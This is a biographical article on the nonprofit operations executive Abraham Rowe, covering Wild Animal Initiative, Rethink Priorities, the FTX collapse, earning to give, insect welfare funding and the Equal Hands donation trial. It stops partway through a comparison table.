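# Abraham Rowe's career: Wild Animal Initiative, Rethink Priorities, Good Structures and after

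## Utility Farm and Wild Animal Initiative, 2016 to 2019

Abraham Rowe is a nonprofit founder and operations executive who has worked mostly for organisations in or close to the effective altruism movement. Rowe was the first executive director of Wild Animal Initiative, a research nonprofit formed in 2019, and then spent four years as chief operating officer of the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Rowe next ran the consultancy Good Structures and directed operations at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and by May 2026 was chief executive of Fairer Fields, a farm animal welfare nonprofit. Rowe has also posted on the EA Forum, the movement's main online discussion site, since at least 2019.

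Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members compare causes as well as charities, and they tend to favour very large problems that few people work on. Wild animal welfare is one such problem. The term means concern for how well individual wild animals live, as distinct from the conservation of species or ecosystems. A frog population, for example, may hold steady for decades even though nearly every tadpole starves or gets eaten. Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that recommends animal charities to donors, puts the number of wild animals at multiple trillions in its 2025 review *Wild Animal Initiative*. Many of them die early and painfully from disease, hunger or predation, and scientists know very little about the quality of their lives. Welfare biology is the proposed academic field that would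 study the welfare of animals in the wild.

Most of Rowe's later career has been in operations, which covers the finance, legal compliance, hiring, staff and administrative work that keeps an organisation running. In a charity with only a few staff, the founder usually does much of this work.

### Mercy For Animals and the start of Utility Farm

Rowe's early work also covered farmed animals. At Mercy For Animals, an advocacy group, Rowe ran the corporate campaigns programme for the United States and Canada, which pressed restaurant companies to ban certain cruel practices in their supply chains. Rowe explained why such campaigns had begun to succeed in *Volunteer Shoutout*, an undated profile by Compassionate Action for Animals, the Minnesota group whose board Rowe joined in April 2017. Through the 1990s and early 2000s, each group had picked its own target. One campaigned against Costco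 over gestation crates, the narrow stalls that hold pregnant sows, while another asked Domino's for vegan cheese. Rowe said that none of this worked, and that companies changed their policies only once all the groups made the same demand together, an end to battery cages for laying hens. Rowe expected most of the caged supply to be gone by 2025 if companies kept their pledges.

Rowe held that job while Utility Farm, a small research group on wild animal welfare, was already running. The group is usually dated to 2016, although the EA Forum wiki entry *Wild Animal Initiative* puts its launch in 2017. Wikipedia names Rowe as the founder, but the biographical note attached to Rowe's *Wild Animal Initiative is hiring an Executive Director* (2019) uses the phrase "helped found", which allows for other founders.

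The Animal Welfare Fund, a pool of donations within the platform EA Funds, gave Utility Farm small grants. EA Funds' *June 2018* report lists $40,000, and its *December 2018* report lists $20,000 more. The December report praised the group's practical focus. By then, Utility Farm had published a report on humane insecticides and was looking for ways to reduce the harm that free-ranging cats do to birds and small mammals.

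### From "intervening" to "stewarding"

The group's founding outlook was far bolder than those projects. In *An ethic of intervention*, published by Utility Farm that April, Rowe (2017) argued for acting in nature on a grand scale. According to an AI-generated abstract, he argued that animal suffering is a pressing moral concern, that humans are obliged to relieve it in nature because they can reduce it significantly, and that their present inaction is a moral failure. Rowe looked forward to a world without animal agriculture, in which people have eradicated diseases and wild animals live in comfort and freedom, and he presented this world as a viable option.

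That argument depends on humans being able to reduce suffering in the wild. If they cannot do so reliably, there is little basis for the obligation, however bad the suffering is. The 2018 philosophy paper *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* raises this objection, arguing that nobody can know that an intervention would not make matters worse.

The same year, Rowe faced a popular version of the objection on a panel at EA Global San Francisco, one of the movement's conferences. Persis Eskander of Wild-Animal Suffering Research chaired the panel, which also included Ozy Brennan of the same group and Kieran Greig of Animal Charity Evaluators. When asked about the record of human meddling in nature, Rowe answered that the usual examples, such as housing developments and factories that dump chemicals into rivers, were never attempts to help wild animals, so their side effects are little evidence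 about projects that are. Rowe added that environmental regulation had already produced a robust practice of impact assessment, which researchers could adapt to measure welfare. Rowe granted that effects over many decades would be hard to foresee, but said short-term ones seemed manageable.

As evidence, Rowe cited contraceptives for wild horses in the western United States, rabies vaccines for raccoons, and the eradication from North America of the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living mammals. These cases show that people can carry out large biological projects in the wild and get the result they planned, but they are weaker evidence about welfare. The screwworm campaign mainly served cattle ranchers, and a deer that escapes the fly may live to compete for scarce winter food. Showing a net gain in welfare would require measurements that welfare biology did not yet have.

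Rowe's vocabulary had changed the most since the essay. Rowe now advised against any use of the word "intervention" and preferred to speak of "stewarding" nature or "participating" in natural systems. The advice came from an experiment that Rowe said Utility Farm had run twice, in which people read versions of a paragraph that differed only in their verbs, and the wording markedly affected how receptive they were.

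Faunalytics, which summarises research for animal advocates, describes a study that closely matches this account in *Wild Animal Suffering*, but does not name the group that ran it. The study recruited 1,371 participants in the United States through MTurk, Amazon's online survey marketplace. They rated three proposals from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong support). The first was that humanity should take steps to reduce wild animals' suffering, even if this significantly changed ecosystems. The second was to redesign habitats to lower rates of infection, disease and predation, even if some species declined or disappeared. The third was to remove or reduce predators and manage their prey directly. Each participant then read one of three paragraphs in favour of action and rated the proposals again.

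| Wording of the paragraph | Support for general "steps" | Support for redesigning habitats and for reducing predators |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | fell by nearly 20% | rose by roughly 5% |
| Active participation | fell by under 10% | rose by roughly 10% |
| Stewardship | fell by under 10% | rose by roughly 10% |

The numbers support Rowe's advice to drop "intervention", but they give no reason to prefer "stewardship" to "participation", since the two did about equally well. They also do not quite match Rowe's description on the panel, which was that "stewardship" reduced the loss of support for projects like removing predators. In the Faunalytics account, support for that proposal rose under every wording, and support fell only on the vague general question. Rowe may have been describing the other run of the test. Because everyone read one of the paragraphs, the changes from before to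 after could partly reflect people answering the same question twice in a few minutes, so the comparison between wordings is more reliable. Researchers have since built better instruments. *Measuring Wild Animal Welfare Attitudes*, by Sleegers, Moss and colleagues, reports four preregistered studies testing a scale that separates caring about wild animals from support for intervening, from idyllic views of nature and from the belief that intervention does not work.

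Eskander asked Rowe how stewarding differed from intervening when the activities were so similar. Rowe replied that conservationists had long used the word "stewarding" and that people associate it with humans being compassionate caretakers. Brennan took a different approach to persuasion throughout the session, urging advocates to say what they believe even when it is strange and off-putting. One objection to careful framing is that people who agree to "stewardship" have not agreed to removing predators. In the study that Faunalytics describes, at least, the questions explicitly mentioned predator removal, so respondents knew what they were rating.

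Rowe also said that many biologists and ecologists agreed that more should be known about the welfare of wild animals, but did not go as far as agreeing that anyone should act on that knowledge. Several times, after a conversation that went well, the academic had looked up the movement, found obscure or controversial material, and become wary of being associated with it. Others told Rowe that they were interested but could not get funding. Rowe suggested approaching the people who decide on grants at large scientific foundations, and asking sympathetic academics for editorials and bibliographies, which cost little to produce.

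### The merger

Wild-Animal Suffering Research, which later merged with Utility Farm to form Wild Animal Initiative, had faced the same academics. Brennan, Eskander and Georgia Ray launched it under the Effective Altruism Foundation with an April 2017 grant, according to EA Funds' *November 2017* report. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Animals in the wild often suffer a great deal*, Eskander said people were far from knowing enough to start interfering with ecosystems, but could already take a few concrete steps, such as killing wild-caught fish less painfully. Utility Farm leaned further towards practical projects, but by mid-2018 both groups and a third, Animal Ethics, had adopted the strategy of building an academic field. EA Funds supported all three at that point because it could not tell whose approach would work best.

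On 21 January 2019 the two groups announced that they were merging. Wild Animal Initiative (2019) gave the reasons plainly: over the previous year both teams had noticed that their work overlapped a great deal and that their values matched. They had drafted a plan and taken it to their staff, their boards and outside people in animal advocacy, who broadly supported it. Rowe became executive director. The new organisation set itself three priorities:

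- to understand the problem, through research in ecology, biology and economics;
- to develop solutions, including near-term ones such as humane insecticides, and to estimate their cost-effectiveness;
- to build an academic community, by funding early-career researchers to do the outreach themselves.

The last of these was a change of course. When a reader on the EA Forum urged the group to focus on laboratory research into altering animals' pain pathways, Wild Animal Initiative replied that both predecessors had spent 2018 trying to interest academics, by offering research money directly and by trying to shift their values, with little success. This bears on what Rowe had said at the conference, because if lack of funding had been the main obstacle, offers of funding should have helped more. Their limited effect suggests that the movement's reputation was the harder problem, or that the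 money on offer was too little to matter. The group now turned to people at the start of their careers, who were less likely to have built their reputations on an established approach. Greig had recommended the reverse on the panel, favoring academics with tenure because they are free to study what they like. Wild Animal Initiative also gave a financial reason in its reply. Laboratory work costs far more than literature reviews, and if universities and outside funders paid for it, a small charity would not have to risk its budget before anyone knew which questions mattered most.

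The Animal Welfare Fund gave the merged group $50,000, according to EA Funds' *March 2019* report. That month Rowe posted a research agenda for establishing welfare biology on the EA Forum.

### Humane insecticides

The insecticide project, which began at Utility Farm, became the merged organisation's main research on near-term interventions. It shows how the group hoped to avoid the objection that helping wild animals does more harm than good. Most projects in the wild change the population of some species, which then affects others. *Improving pest management for wild insect welfare*, the Wild Animal Initiative report that concluded the project in December 2019, illustrates how uncertain these effects are with the example of wolves, whose decline might or might not lead to more coyotes, fewer foxes, more mice and more ticks. Farmers, however, already kill vast numbers of insects. If a farmer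 switches to a product that kills just as many insects but hurts them less, the insect population will be the same size as it would have been otherwise, so the change is much less likely to affect other species.

Wild Animal Initiative's *Humane insecticides*, an update published in February 2019 while Rowe was in charge, estimated that American farmers treat about 100 million acres with lethal insecticides each year. This kills or harms some 3.5 quadrillion insects, or around 35 million per acre. The report found mixed evidence on whether insects suffer. Mantises carry on behaving normally after losing a limb or while a mate is eating them, which is hard to reconcile with pain as vertebrates show it. Simple avoidance is weak evidence of pain, because a reflex can pull a body away from harm, and a nervous system can become sensitised to injury, without any central processing. But some insects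 learn to avoid heat or electric shock and put escaping it ahead of feeding and mating, and their behaviour can be flexible enough to suggest that the brain is integrating information. The report concluded that nobody could dismiss the possibility of insect pain, and noted that even sceptical researchers advise precautions, such as anaesthetising invertebrates before dissection.

The project went ahead on the argument that the expected benefit of a switch would be large even if insects were unlikely to be sentient. That benefit is *N* × *p* × *d*, where *N* is the number of insects the switch reaches, *p* is the probability that they can feel pain, and *d* is the average amount of suffering it spares each one if they can. If every treated acre changed product, the expected number of insects spared some suffering would be 3.5 trillion a year, even with *p* at only one in a thousand.

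The difficulty was estimating *d*. The team built a database of 255 insecticides and began to record how each one kills, but found little on how a poisoned insect might experience the process, so it fell back on ranking products by speed. The December report found that compounds acting on nerves and muscles, such as organophosphates and pyrethroids, work faster than growth regulators or the bacterial toxins known as Bt. Speed is an imperfect stand-in for pain, though, since a quick death can be agonising, and the report did not recommend any product as more humane. If it is unclear whether *d* is positive for a given switch, a huge *N* is no help, because it would magnify a mistake as readily as an improvement. The report also left open which species each product hits on which crops, and how dense a pest must become before spraying pays for itself. Some discussion of the idea has continued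 on the EA Forum, where Vasco Grilo posted an analysis in January 2025 of what paying farmers to use more humane pesticides would achieve.

### Resignation and succession

Rowe left before the report was finished. On 29 April 2019, a little over three months after the merger, Rowe stepped down from the board and announced a resignation as executive director, effective in July. Rowe said it had become clear since the merger that the work's long-term success depended on building academic communities, and that the organisation needed someone "better positioned to lead this effort". Rowe conceded that the organisation might have held itself back by not starting the search for that person sooner.

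The choice of successor fits that explanation. On 8 July Wild Animal Initiative (2019) named Mal Graham, one of its researchers, to replace Rowe, who moved to an advisory position. Graham had studied physics and philosophy at Oxford and was completing a doctorate in engineering mechanics at Virginia Tech on how snakes jump and glide. Graham had already been leading the organisation's academic field-building, and the organisation credited Graham and the other research staff with completely rethinking that work over the previous six months. Both the organisation and its field were very small. That summer Wild Animal Initiative was trying to raise $50,000, and it estimated that its staff accounted for about half of the hours spent on these issues worldwide.

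Wild Animal Initiative has kept its academic strategy. Animal Charity Evaluators still recommended the organisation in 2025, by which time it had awarded $4.7 million to 72 research projects in under three years. In August 2026, Luke Hecht announced on the EA Forum that the organisation was starting a third phase of field-building.

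## Chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities, 2020 to 2024

Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that advises donors and charities on how to do more good. Its work covers animal welfare, global health and development, and artificial intelligence policy. Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded it in 2018 and ran it as co-chief executives. Rethink Priorities hired Rowe in May 2020 as director of operations, although his later biographies give his title as chief operating officer for the whole period. Rethink Priorities names only Davis and Wildeford as co-founders, though some accounts include Rowe.

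The move made sense for someone from wild animal welfare. Before Rowe joined, staff spent 80% of their time on research about farmed and wild animals, and also studied nuclear winter and surveyed the EA movement, according to Rethink Priorities' *What's your funding gap to hire Peter full-time?*. The organisation was incubated inside another nonprofit, Rethink Charity. It set up its own board and became legally independent in 2020, as Davis (2020) reports in *Rethink Priorities 2020 impact and 2021 strategy*. A group that leaves its parent has to run its own payroll, accounts and contracts, so a director of operations had many systems to set up.

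### Running the organisation

Rowe oversaw everything except the research. In August 2024 he wrote in the thread *abrahamrowe's Quick takes* (begun in 2021) that his duties had included finance, human resources, communications, fundraising and fiscal sponsorship. He also said that the staff under the organisation's legal umbrella had grown from around 10 to over 100 in his four years.

Much of that growth came in 2022. Rethink Priorities hired 32 people that year and expected to end it with 58 permanent staff, so about half of the organisation was new (Rethink Priorities, 2022). The operations staff also grew to include an organisational psychology researcher and a manager for projects and training. In March, Rowe advertised jobs on two teams, Core Operations and Special Projects. Special Projects handled fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity gives a project its legal status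 and administration.

People starting a think tank in the United States would normally have to incorporate, find a board, apply for charitable status, and set up payroll and accounts before most foundations would fund them. A sponsor lets them skip most of this. It first evaluates the project, because it will be legally responsible for what the project does. The two sides then sign an agreement, and donors give to the sponsor, which sets the money aside for the project. The sponsor employs the staff, pays the bills and files the accounts, while the founders direct the work. A project that does well can later become a separate charity. Rethink Priorities sponsored the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, in this way. Rowe's total of over 100 presumably includes people at sponsored projects, since Rethink Priorities put its own staff at a little over 60.

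Rowe estimated in an EA Forum comment that Rethink Priorities had spent around $13,976,000 in its lifetime, which had paid for 150 to 160 years of full-time work. Its own staff did 95 to 100 of those years, and outside collaborators did 55 to 60. This comes to roughly $90,000 per year of work, including overheads. The comment has no visible date, but Rowe posted it while he was chief operating officer, after another comment about a January 2023 deadline for board applications.

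Rowe also defended the way EA organisations use the word "operations". Another commenter had complained that elsewhere it means an organisation's main function, while in EA it means whatever back-office work the chief executive doesn't care about. Rowe replied that American nonprofits generally use the word much as EA does, and that small ones need a generalist because none of the tasks is a full-time job. He thought EA organisations had an advantage because many other nonprofits are under pressure to keep administrative costs low, which Charity Navigator considers when it rates American charities. Those nonprofits can easily look lean by hiring fewer operations staff and leaving the paperwork to programme managers, whose time may be better spent on other work.

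Rowe was much less sure that his own operations work had mattered, because he thought operations staff were relatively easy to find. He guessed that about 15 of the last 20 or so people he had hired by November 2023 had beaten another candidate who also seemed worth hiring. For junior posts, the final choice often felt arbitrary. The main recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism reported nearly the opposite, saying that the gap between the top two candidates was usually large and that the first choice might be twice as valuable. Rowe suggested that the difference arose because Rethink Priorities screened operations candidates less heavily for cultural fit, which would leave more of them in the running. He also pointed out that neither side could check its impressions, because an employer never sees how the rejected candidate would have done.

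### Counting farmed insects

Rowe kept publishing research, mostly on invertebrates. He posted the best known of these studies, *Insects raised for food and feed*, in June 2020. Companies raise crickets, mealworms and fly larvae as food for people and, more often, as feed for fish, poultry and pets. Rowe estimated that farms raised between 1 trillion and 1.2 trillion insects a year, with 79 billion to 94 billion alive on any given day. He later said the paper mattered because nobody else had published anything like it, so it gave academics a figure to cite.

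In a comment from about October 2024, Rowe guessed that the industry was farming at least four to seven times as many insects as in 2020, because it was industrialising and had opened several large factories. That would mean 4 trillion to 8.4 trillion insects a year. He did not show a calculation.

Two shorter studies dealt with insects that people kill for materials. One (April 2021) covered the scale of silk production and its welfare problems. The other (February 2020) was about cochineals, small cactus-dwelling insects used to make the red dye carmine. Rowe suggested that harvesting fewer of them could reduce their suffering. Saulius Šimčikas, another animal welfare researcher, was highly sceptical, and Rowe has conceded that if Šimčikas is right, the study mildly misled some people, a few of them influential. As far as Rowe knows, nobody acted on it. Wild Animal Initiative had a similar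 problem with insecticides, where counting the affected animals was far easier than finding evidence that a change would help them.

Rowe's larger regret about the farming research was that it drew too much attention to farms and too little to insecticides. By Wild Animal Initiative's estimate, insecticides on American farmland alone affect about 3,000 times as many insects a year as Rowe's 2020 figure for all the world's insect farms. Even if the farmed number has since grown sevenfold, the ratio is still over 400. But the difference in suffering may be much smaller, because people control a farmed insect's conditions for its whole life, while a humane insecticide would change only how an insect dies.

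Rowe had been urging donors and animal groups to take insects seriously since around 2017, with little success, and he called his lack of strategy on insect farming his biggest failure in EA. His best guess was that he should have started a group to work on the problem, or got someone else to, instead of lobbying existing ones. Rethink Priorities later tried this. In June 2022 Wildeford wrote that it was looking for someone to run an Insect Welfare Project full-time, and that such work was harder to fund than other EA causes.

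### "Critiques of EA that I want to read"

By 2022 money was no longer scarce in most of EA. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had made its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a billionaire, and he had become one of EA's largest donors. Rowe was uneasy about the change. That April he drafted a post about what he believed was probably illegal election manipulation within EA, and he considered quitting both his job and the movement. He never published the draft, and has since said he is unsure whether he was right.

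Two months later he published a different kind of criticism. The EA Forum had announced a prize contest for critiques of the movement on 1 June (*Criticism and red teaming contest*). In *Critiques of EA that I want to read*, Rowe (2022) listed thirteen critiques he hoped others would write, though he didn't endorse all of them. A few were philosophical. For example, he wanted a proper defence of person-affecting views, which hold that something can be bad only if it is bad for some particular person. On such a view, it may be no loss if future people are never born, which weakens one of the main arguments for preventing human extinction.

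Most of the list, though, was about money and power. Rowe argued that EA claims to believe in the wisdom of groups but lets a few people decide where its funds go. Those funders try to guess what the others will do so they can avoid paying for something another would have covered, and the charity sometimes ends up short of money. They also offer the best-paid and most prestigious jobs, which may draw the strongest researchers from exploratory work into grantmaking. Newcomers struggle because getting a grant depends on knowing the funders and the terms they use.

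A grantmaker who posts as calebp gave the most substantial reply on funding. He said the big funders generally tried to be open with one another, and he seldom saw a charity lose out because funders were guessing at one another's plans. He also knew of many well-connected people whom his colleagues had turned down. Rowe answered with two cases from organisations he had worked with, in which several funders wanted a project to go ahead, each assumed that someone else would pay, and the project was not fully funded. He described another case in which a funder rejected a promising project from outside EA, then changed its mind after Rowe pitched it in person. Rowe used this to illustrate the language barrier, but it fits his point about relationships at least as well. Calebp said the exchange had resolved some of their disagreement. Three anecdotes cannot show how common these problems are,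 but a grantmaker is also badly placed to notice them, because the shortfall appears in the charity's accounts.

In the item that drew the most private agreement, Rowe wrote that people were justified in fearing for their careers if they criticised EA's leaders, and that he had cut several good-faith points from the list because they might harm him or his employer. When a reader offered to publish such criticisms anonymously, Rowe replied that many of the important ones rely on inside knowledge that would identify the author. His own case gives mixed evidence on whether such fears are justified. The post was very popular, and one of his two bosses soon published a list in what he called Abraham's style, *21 criticisms of EA I'm thinking about* (Wildeford, 2022). But Rowe had already removed the points he thought dangerous, so the warm reception is weak evidence of how people would have reacted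 to those.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, unable to return billions of dollars to its customers. On 23 November Rowe posted *Rethink Priorities' Leadership Statement on the FTX situation*, a response by Wildeford, Davis and colleagues among the organization's executives and board. Rowe signed it, as did Kieran Greig, who had been on the wild animal welfare panel with him in 2017.

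The leaders said that Rethink Priorities was stable and would not lay anyone off or cut salaries. They had already been counting promised cryptocurrency donations as less reliable than others. In August, in one of their regular crisis exercises, they had simulated losing all FTX funding. They had picked FTX because it gave them a lot of money and cryptocurrency projects often fail, and they stressed that they had no inside information. They regretted not sharing their assessment of the risk with the rest of the movement.

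Rethink Priorities still paused most new hiring for three teams: General Longtermism (which worked on humanity's long-term future), Surveys, and Special Projects. All three had based part of their plans on FTX money, whether it went to Rethink Priorities or to others in the movement. The organisation made an exception for a Special Projects hiring round already under way, since it needed people to evaluate and take on new sponsored projects. In the comments, a staff member added that some research jobs due to open the next month would have to wait until later in 2023.

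Clawbacks were also possible. When a company goes bankrupt, a court can order people who received money from it beforehand to return some of it to pay creditors. For a charity, this can be worse than losing a future grant, because it may already have spent the money on salaries. Rethink Priorities had lawyers looking into its exposure, and it named Rowe as the contact for other organisations with the same worry. He could not give them legal advice, but he could tell them how Rethink Priorities was responding.

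Most of the argument in the comments was about the sentence in which the leaders condemned, "in the strongest possible terms", any potential fraud or misuse of customers' funds and trust at FTX. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, objected that they could not know enough to say this. He argued that fraud is a broad category, and that some of what happened at FTX might turn out to be a junior employee's honest mistake, or a minor breach that contradictory regulations had made unavoidable. If Rethink Priorities later defended such a person, he said, readers who had trusted the sentence would feel deceived. He thought that a movement devoted to careful ethics should condemn only what it knew about, and he disliked joint statements in general because they often express things that no signatory fully believes.

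Several people defended the wording. One pointed out that Habryka had put "unequivocally condemn all fraud" in quotation marks, when the leaders had referred only to events at FTX. Another argued that each sentence of a public statement has to stand on its own because journalists quote single sentences, and that a milder one would have misrepresented how strongly the signatories felt. A third predicted that almost everyone would take the wording to mean that stealing $8 billion from customers is bad. Habryka conceded that the average reader would probably not feel betrayed, but still expected many of the movement's most engaged members to take the words literally. A commenter who had read an early draft then admitted they had thought "strongest possible terms" made little sense, and regretted not speaking up.

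Habryka was right about the phrase, since the signatories could surely imagine worse things to condemn. His objection to the scope is weaker, because the sentence can easily be read as being about fraud against customers, which would exclude most of his examples. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, but Habryka had never doubted that serious fraud was likely, and he agreed that a post from Rethink Priorities was better than none.

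### The case for earning to give

The collapse had shown how exposed EA charities were to a single donor, and in November 2023 Rowe proposed more earning to give as a remedy. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate a large part of the income. It had been one of EA's best-known ideas, but by then most people Rowe met in the movement wanted to work for an EA organisation instead. In *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA*, Rowe (2023) called this a huge loss.

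He began by comparing his two employers. Rowe had started Utility Farm on a salary of about $35,000, and spent perhaps $300 a month of his own money on it until a gift of around $500 let it pay for supplies or a contractor. By 2018 it had about 50 supporters and could have survived losing any one of them. Rethink Priorities had roughly 100 times the revenue and 30 times the staff, but only about as many donors giving over $1,000. Rowe found the larger organisation more precarious. Although he did not do the fundraising himself, he spent an unfortunate amount of time worrying about it.

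The argument is about donors who give between $1,000 and $25,000 a year, which many doctors, lawyers and software engineers can afford. Suppose a charity needs $1 million. One very large donor can supply it, but the charity may close if that donor changes their mind. Raising it through $25 gifts would take 40,000 people, far more than a small research group could hope to recruit. Rowe preferred a few dozen mid-sized donors, whom the charity could keep informed with some emails and calls. If a few left, the charity would survive, and if many left at once, that would be a useful warning about its work. His number is optimistic, because 40 donors are enough only if each gives the full $25,000. At $5,000 each, the charity would need 200.

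Rowe thought the movement as a whole would benefit too. With more donors, one person's bad decision would do less harm, and spending would better match members' views about which causes matter. If 5,000 more people each gave $20,000 a year, they would add $100 million annually.

Gregory Lewis accepted that a charity is better off with many donors, and would perhaps prefer $800,000 from a reasonable number of people to $1 million from one, but not to $2 million from one. He argued that Rowe's own comparison supported the opposite conclusion, since Rethink Priorities had started later than Utility Farm and grown 100 times larger, and Utility Farm's staff would surely have swapped places with it despite its fundraising difficulties. Recruiting 5,000 such donors would also take a huge effort, and Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, had given about as much to animal causes alone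 in 2022 as all 5,000 would give in total.

When another reader raised the same doubt about numbers, Rowe replied that the movement had spent tens of millions of dollars on recruitment but hardly any of it on promoting earning to give to ordinary professionals, so nobody knew how many would respond. He also set a more modest target. An organisation with a $10 million budget should get no more than $4 million from any one funder, and perhaps 15% to 20% from mid-sized donors. This partly accommodates Lewis's view, since the large funders would remain but none would dominate.

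Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who earned enough to be a mid-sized donor, said he would hesitate to support a group that Open Philanthropy had rejected or dropped, because its staff had probably spent longer on the question than he had. If most donors think like this, a charity that had recruited hundreds of them could still lose them all when one large funder withdraws. Wildeford answered that Open Philanthropy lacked the capacity to evaluate everything, so it missed good projects, especially new ones. That argument helps a start-up more than an established charity that has just lost its main grant. Rowe called Nanda's point one of the better arguments against him and suggested, as a compromise, about five times as many pooled funds, each with its own grantmakers and a wider range of donors. Charities could then appeal to more than one group of experts, although professional grantmakers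 would keep much of the power.

In the August 2024 post, Rowe was 85% confident that most people interested in EA should earn to give, up from 60% in 2014. He explained that he wanted fewer people trying to get direct work, not fewer people doing it. This follows from what he had seen in hiring. If the runner-up for a job would have done it nearly as well, another good applicant adds little compared with another donor, whose entire donation is additional.

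### Leaving

Rowe left Rethink Priorities in the first half of 2024. He was still publishing with it on 16 April, when he and the organisation's account jointly posted a summary of research on how arthropods evolved the ability to detect injury. By 14 June, when the philosopher Bob Fischer posted an appeal for money for insect welfare science, Rowe was its former chief operating officer. Neither Rowe nor Rethink Priorities appears to have announced the departure or given a reason for it. In July the organisation made Davis its sole chief executive, and Wildeford moved to work on artificial intelligence. The announcement does not mention Rowe, and there is no evidence that his departure was connected to these changes.

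## Good Structures, 2024 to 2025

After leaving Rethink Priorities, Rowe started Good Structures, a consultancy that did operations work for other nonprofits. He wrote on its website that the idea came from his own frustrations. As a founder, he had spent far too much time on compliance paperwork, finance and staffing, and the outside providers he tried had disappointed him. At Rethink Priorities he had several operations teams, but providers were still unreliable, and when the organisation needed help quickly, it took months to get a new employee or contractor working.

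Good Structures offered to run the whole back office for small charities, including bookkeeping, recruitment and grant administration. It also hired out "fractional" chief operating and finance officers, experienced executives who give each client part of their week. Larger organisations could buy help with a single project, such as opening a foreign subsidiary or moving to a new finance system, two examples from Good Structures' *Consulting and advising* page. The firm said it could often start within 48 hours in an emergency, such as a key employee's sudden departure.

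Rowe deliberately kept the firm small to protect the quality of its work, and its website listed six people, including him. He already knew the work of at least two colleagues from Rethink Priorities, where Romina Wojcik had been a senior operations manager and Melissa Bonner had managed people and culture. But a small team makes it harder to start new jobs in two days, as the firm promised, because it is less likely that anyone has time to spare.

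### Clients

Good Structures, which gave its location as Philadelphia, advertised to fast-growing organisations, grantmakers and nonprofits in general. IAPS's *Abraham Rowe*, a later biography on the website of the AI policy think tank where he is now treasurer, describes it more narrowly as a "boutique operations consulting firm for AI governance and safety organizations". Both descriptions may be accurate, since the firm could have advertised widely and still found most of its customers in one field. GovAI's *Abraham Rowe* mentions only a nonprofit operations consultancy.

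The firm does not seem to have published a list of clients. It claimed experience "with and for" nonprofits of one to over a hundred staff, which probably includes Rowe's former employers. EA UK, which supports the movement's members in Britain, was fairly clearly a client. In June 2025 Rowe posted an advertisement for its new director, with a Good Structures address for suggesting candidates. The director would be EA UK's only employee, so once the old director left, it had nobody on staff to run the search.

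The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with the worst outcomes that advanced AI could cause, was probably a second client. According to CLR, Rowe was its fractional chief operating officer throughout 2025 and later became an adviser. Good Structures sold this service, but CLR does not mention the firm, so he may have had a separate contract. Rowe dates his formal involvement in EA to September 2014, when he wrote to CLR, then called the Foundational Research Institute, to ask about volunteering.

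### A fund for insect research

Rowe also returned to insect welfare, which he regretted having done too little about. In June 2024 he launched the Arthropoda Foundation with Fischer, a professor at Texas State University, and Daniela Waldhorn, who directs animal welfare research at Rethink Priorities. The foundation funds scientists who study what is good and bad for insects kept by people (Fischer, Waldhorn and Rowe, 2024, *Help Fund Insect Welfare Science*).

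The Arthropoda Foundation's founders argued that ordinary science funders would not pay for this work and that EA donors mostly supported advocacy. Laboratories also need reliable funding, because a professor has to commit now to a graduate student who will start next year and finish two years later. That is risky if donations could stop in a few months. Individual donors find it hard to judge proposals, and few can afford a whole study. Universities take a share of gifts as overhead, and the fund could avoid some of this by having its volunteer board reimburse researchers' costs directly. The foundation thought it could easily spend about $100,000 a year at first. When a reader asked why it would not also support campaigns against insect farming, the founders replied that experiments were especially hard to fund and that the industry could not improve its practices without them.

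By November the fund had found three promising projects but could pay for only one, according to the Arthropoda Foundation's *Support Critical Research on Insect Welfare*. The first, at about $67,000, would develop a way to stun black soldier fly larvae with electricity before slaughter, since farms regularly microwave, bake or boil insects alive. The second, at $20,000 to $100,000, would test how crowding and feed affect the insects. The third, at about $53,000, would use microphones to detect distress early. Farmers otherwise rely mainly on death rates, so they notice a problem only after the animals have suffered.

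The fund grew, and in 2025 the Arthropoda Foundation granted about $160,000 to seven studies. It was $55,000 short of its target for 2026. By then, Fischer and Mal Graham, Rowe's successor at Wild Animal Initiative, were making most of the decisions.

One reader of the original appeal did not see how anyone could take insects seriously without concluding that mites and nematodes matter more than almost everything else. Rowe replied that he had taken insects seriously for longer than nearly anyone in EA, and that he thought roughly none of the movement's resources should go to nematodes because the evidence that they have experiences is much weaker than it is for insects.

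Vasco Grilo pressed the point in 2025. He estimated that there are 12.8 billion soil nematodes for every farmed fly larva or mealworm, so even a tiny chance that nematodes can suffer could make them matter more in total than the farmed insects. He also saw no reason for the chance to drop sharply below insects. By his figures, a chicken has about 20,000 times as many neurons as a fly larva, while the larva has only three times as many as a springtail, a tiny soil animal. Fischer refused to assign probabilities and preferred to take precautions where there is experimental evidence of feeling. Experiments on fruit flies have found such signs, including anxiety-like states that drugs relieve, but nobody has comparable evidence for mites or nematodes. With this approach, Fischer avoids having to prioritise nematodes, but he also gives up the argument from numbers that had justified the humane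 insecticide project. Grilo noted that someone with Fischer's caution could just as easily limit their concern to vertebrates.

### Equal Hands

Rowe had complained in 2022 that a few people decide where EA's money goes. His next project was a small attempt to change that. Rowe (2024), in *Announcing Equal Hands*, invited donors to a six-month trial in which everyone who gave at least $25 in a month would have an equal say over the whole month's donations. Each round had four steps:

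1. Each donor pledged an amount and divided one vote among five causes: animal welfare, global health, global catastrophic risks (such as pandemics and dangerous AI), EA community building and climate change.
2. Rowe added up the pledges and averaged the votes to find how much each cause should get.
3. On the 16th he told donors how much to give to which cause, following their own preferences where he could.
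4. Donors chose from a list of charities within that cause, gave to them directly and sent in receipts by the end of the month.

A founding donor would cover up to $500 a month in broken pledges, and anyone who broke a second pledge would have to leave. Because Rowe never handled the money, he did not need to set up a legal fund.

Rowe's example has three donors. Donor A pledges $500 and splits their vote equally between catastrophic risks and animal welfare. Donor B pledges $50 and votes only for catastrophic risks, and Donor C pledges $100 and votes only for global health. The pool is $650, and the average vote is 50% for catastrophic risks, 33.3% for global health and 16.7% for animal welfare.

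| Cause | If each donor follows their own vote | Under Equal Hands |
|---|---|---|
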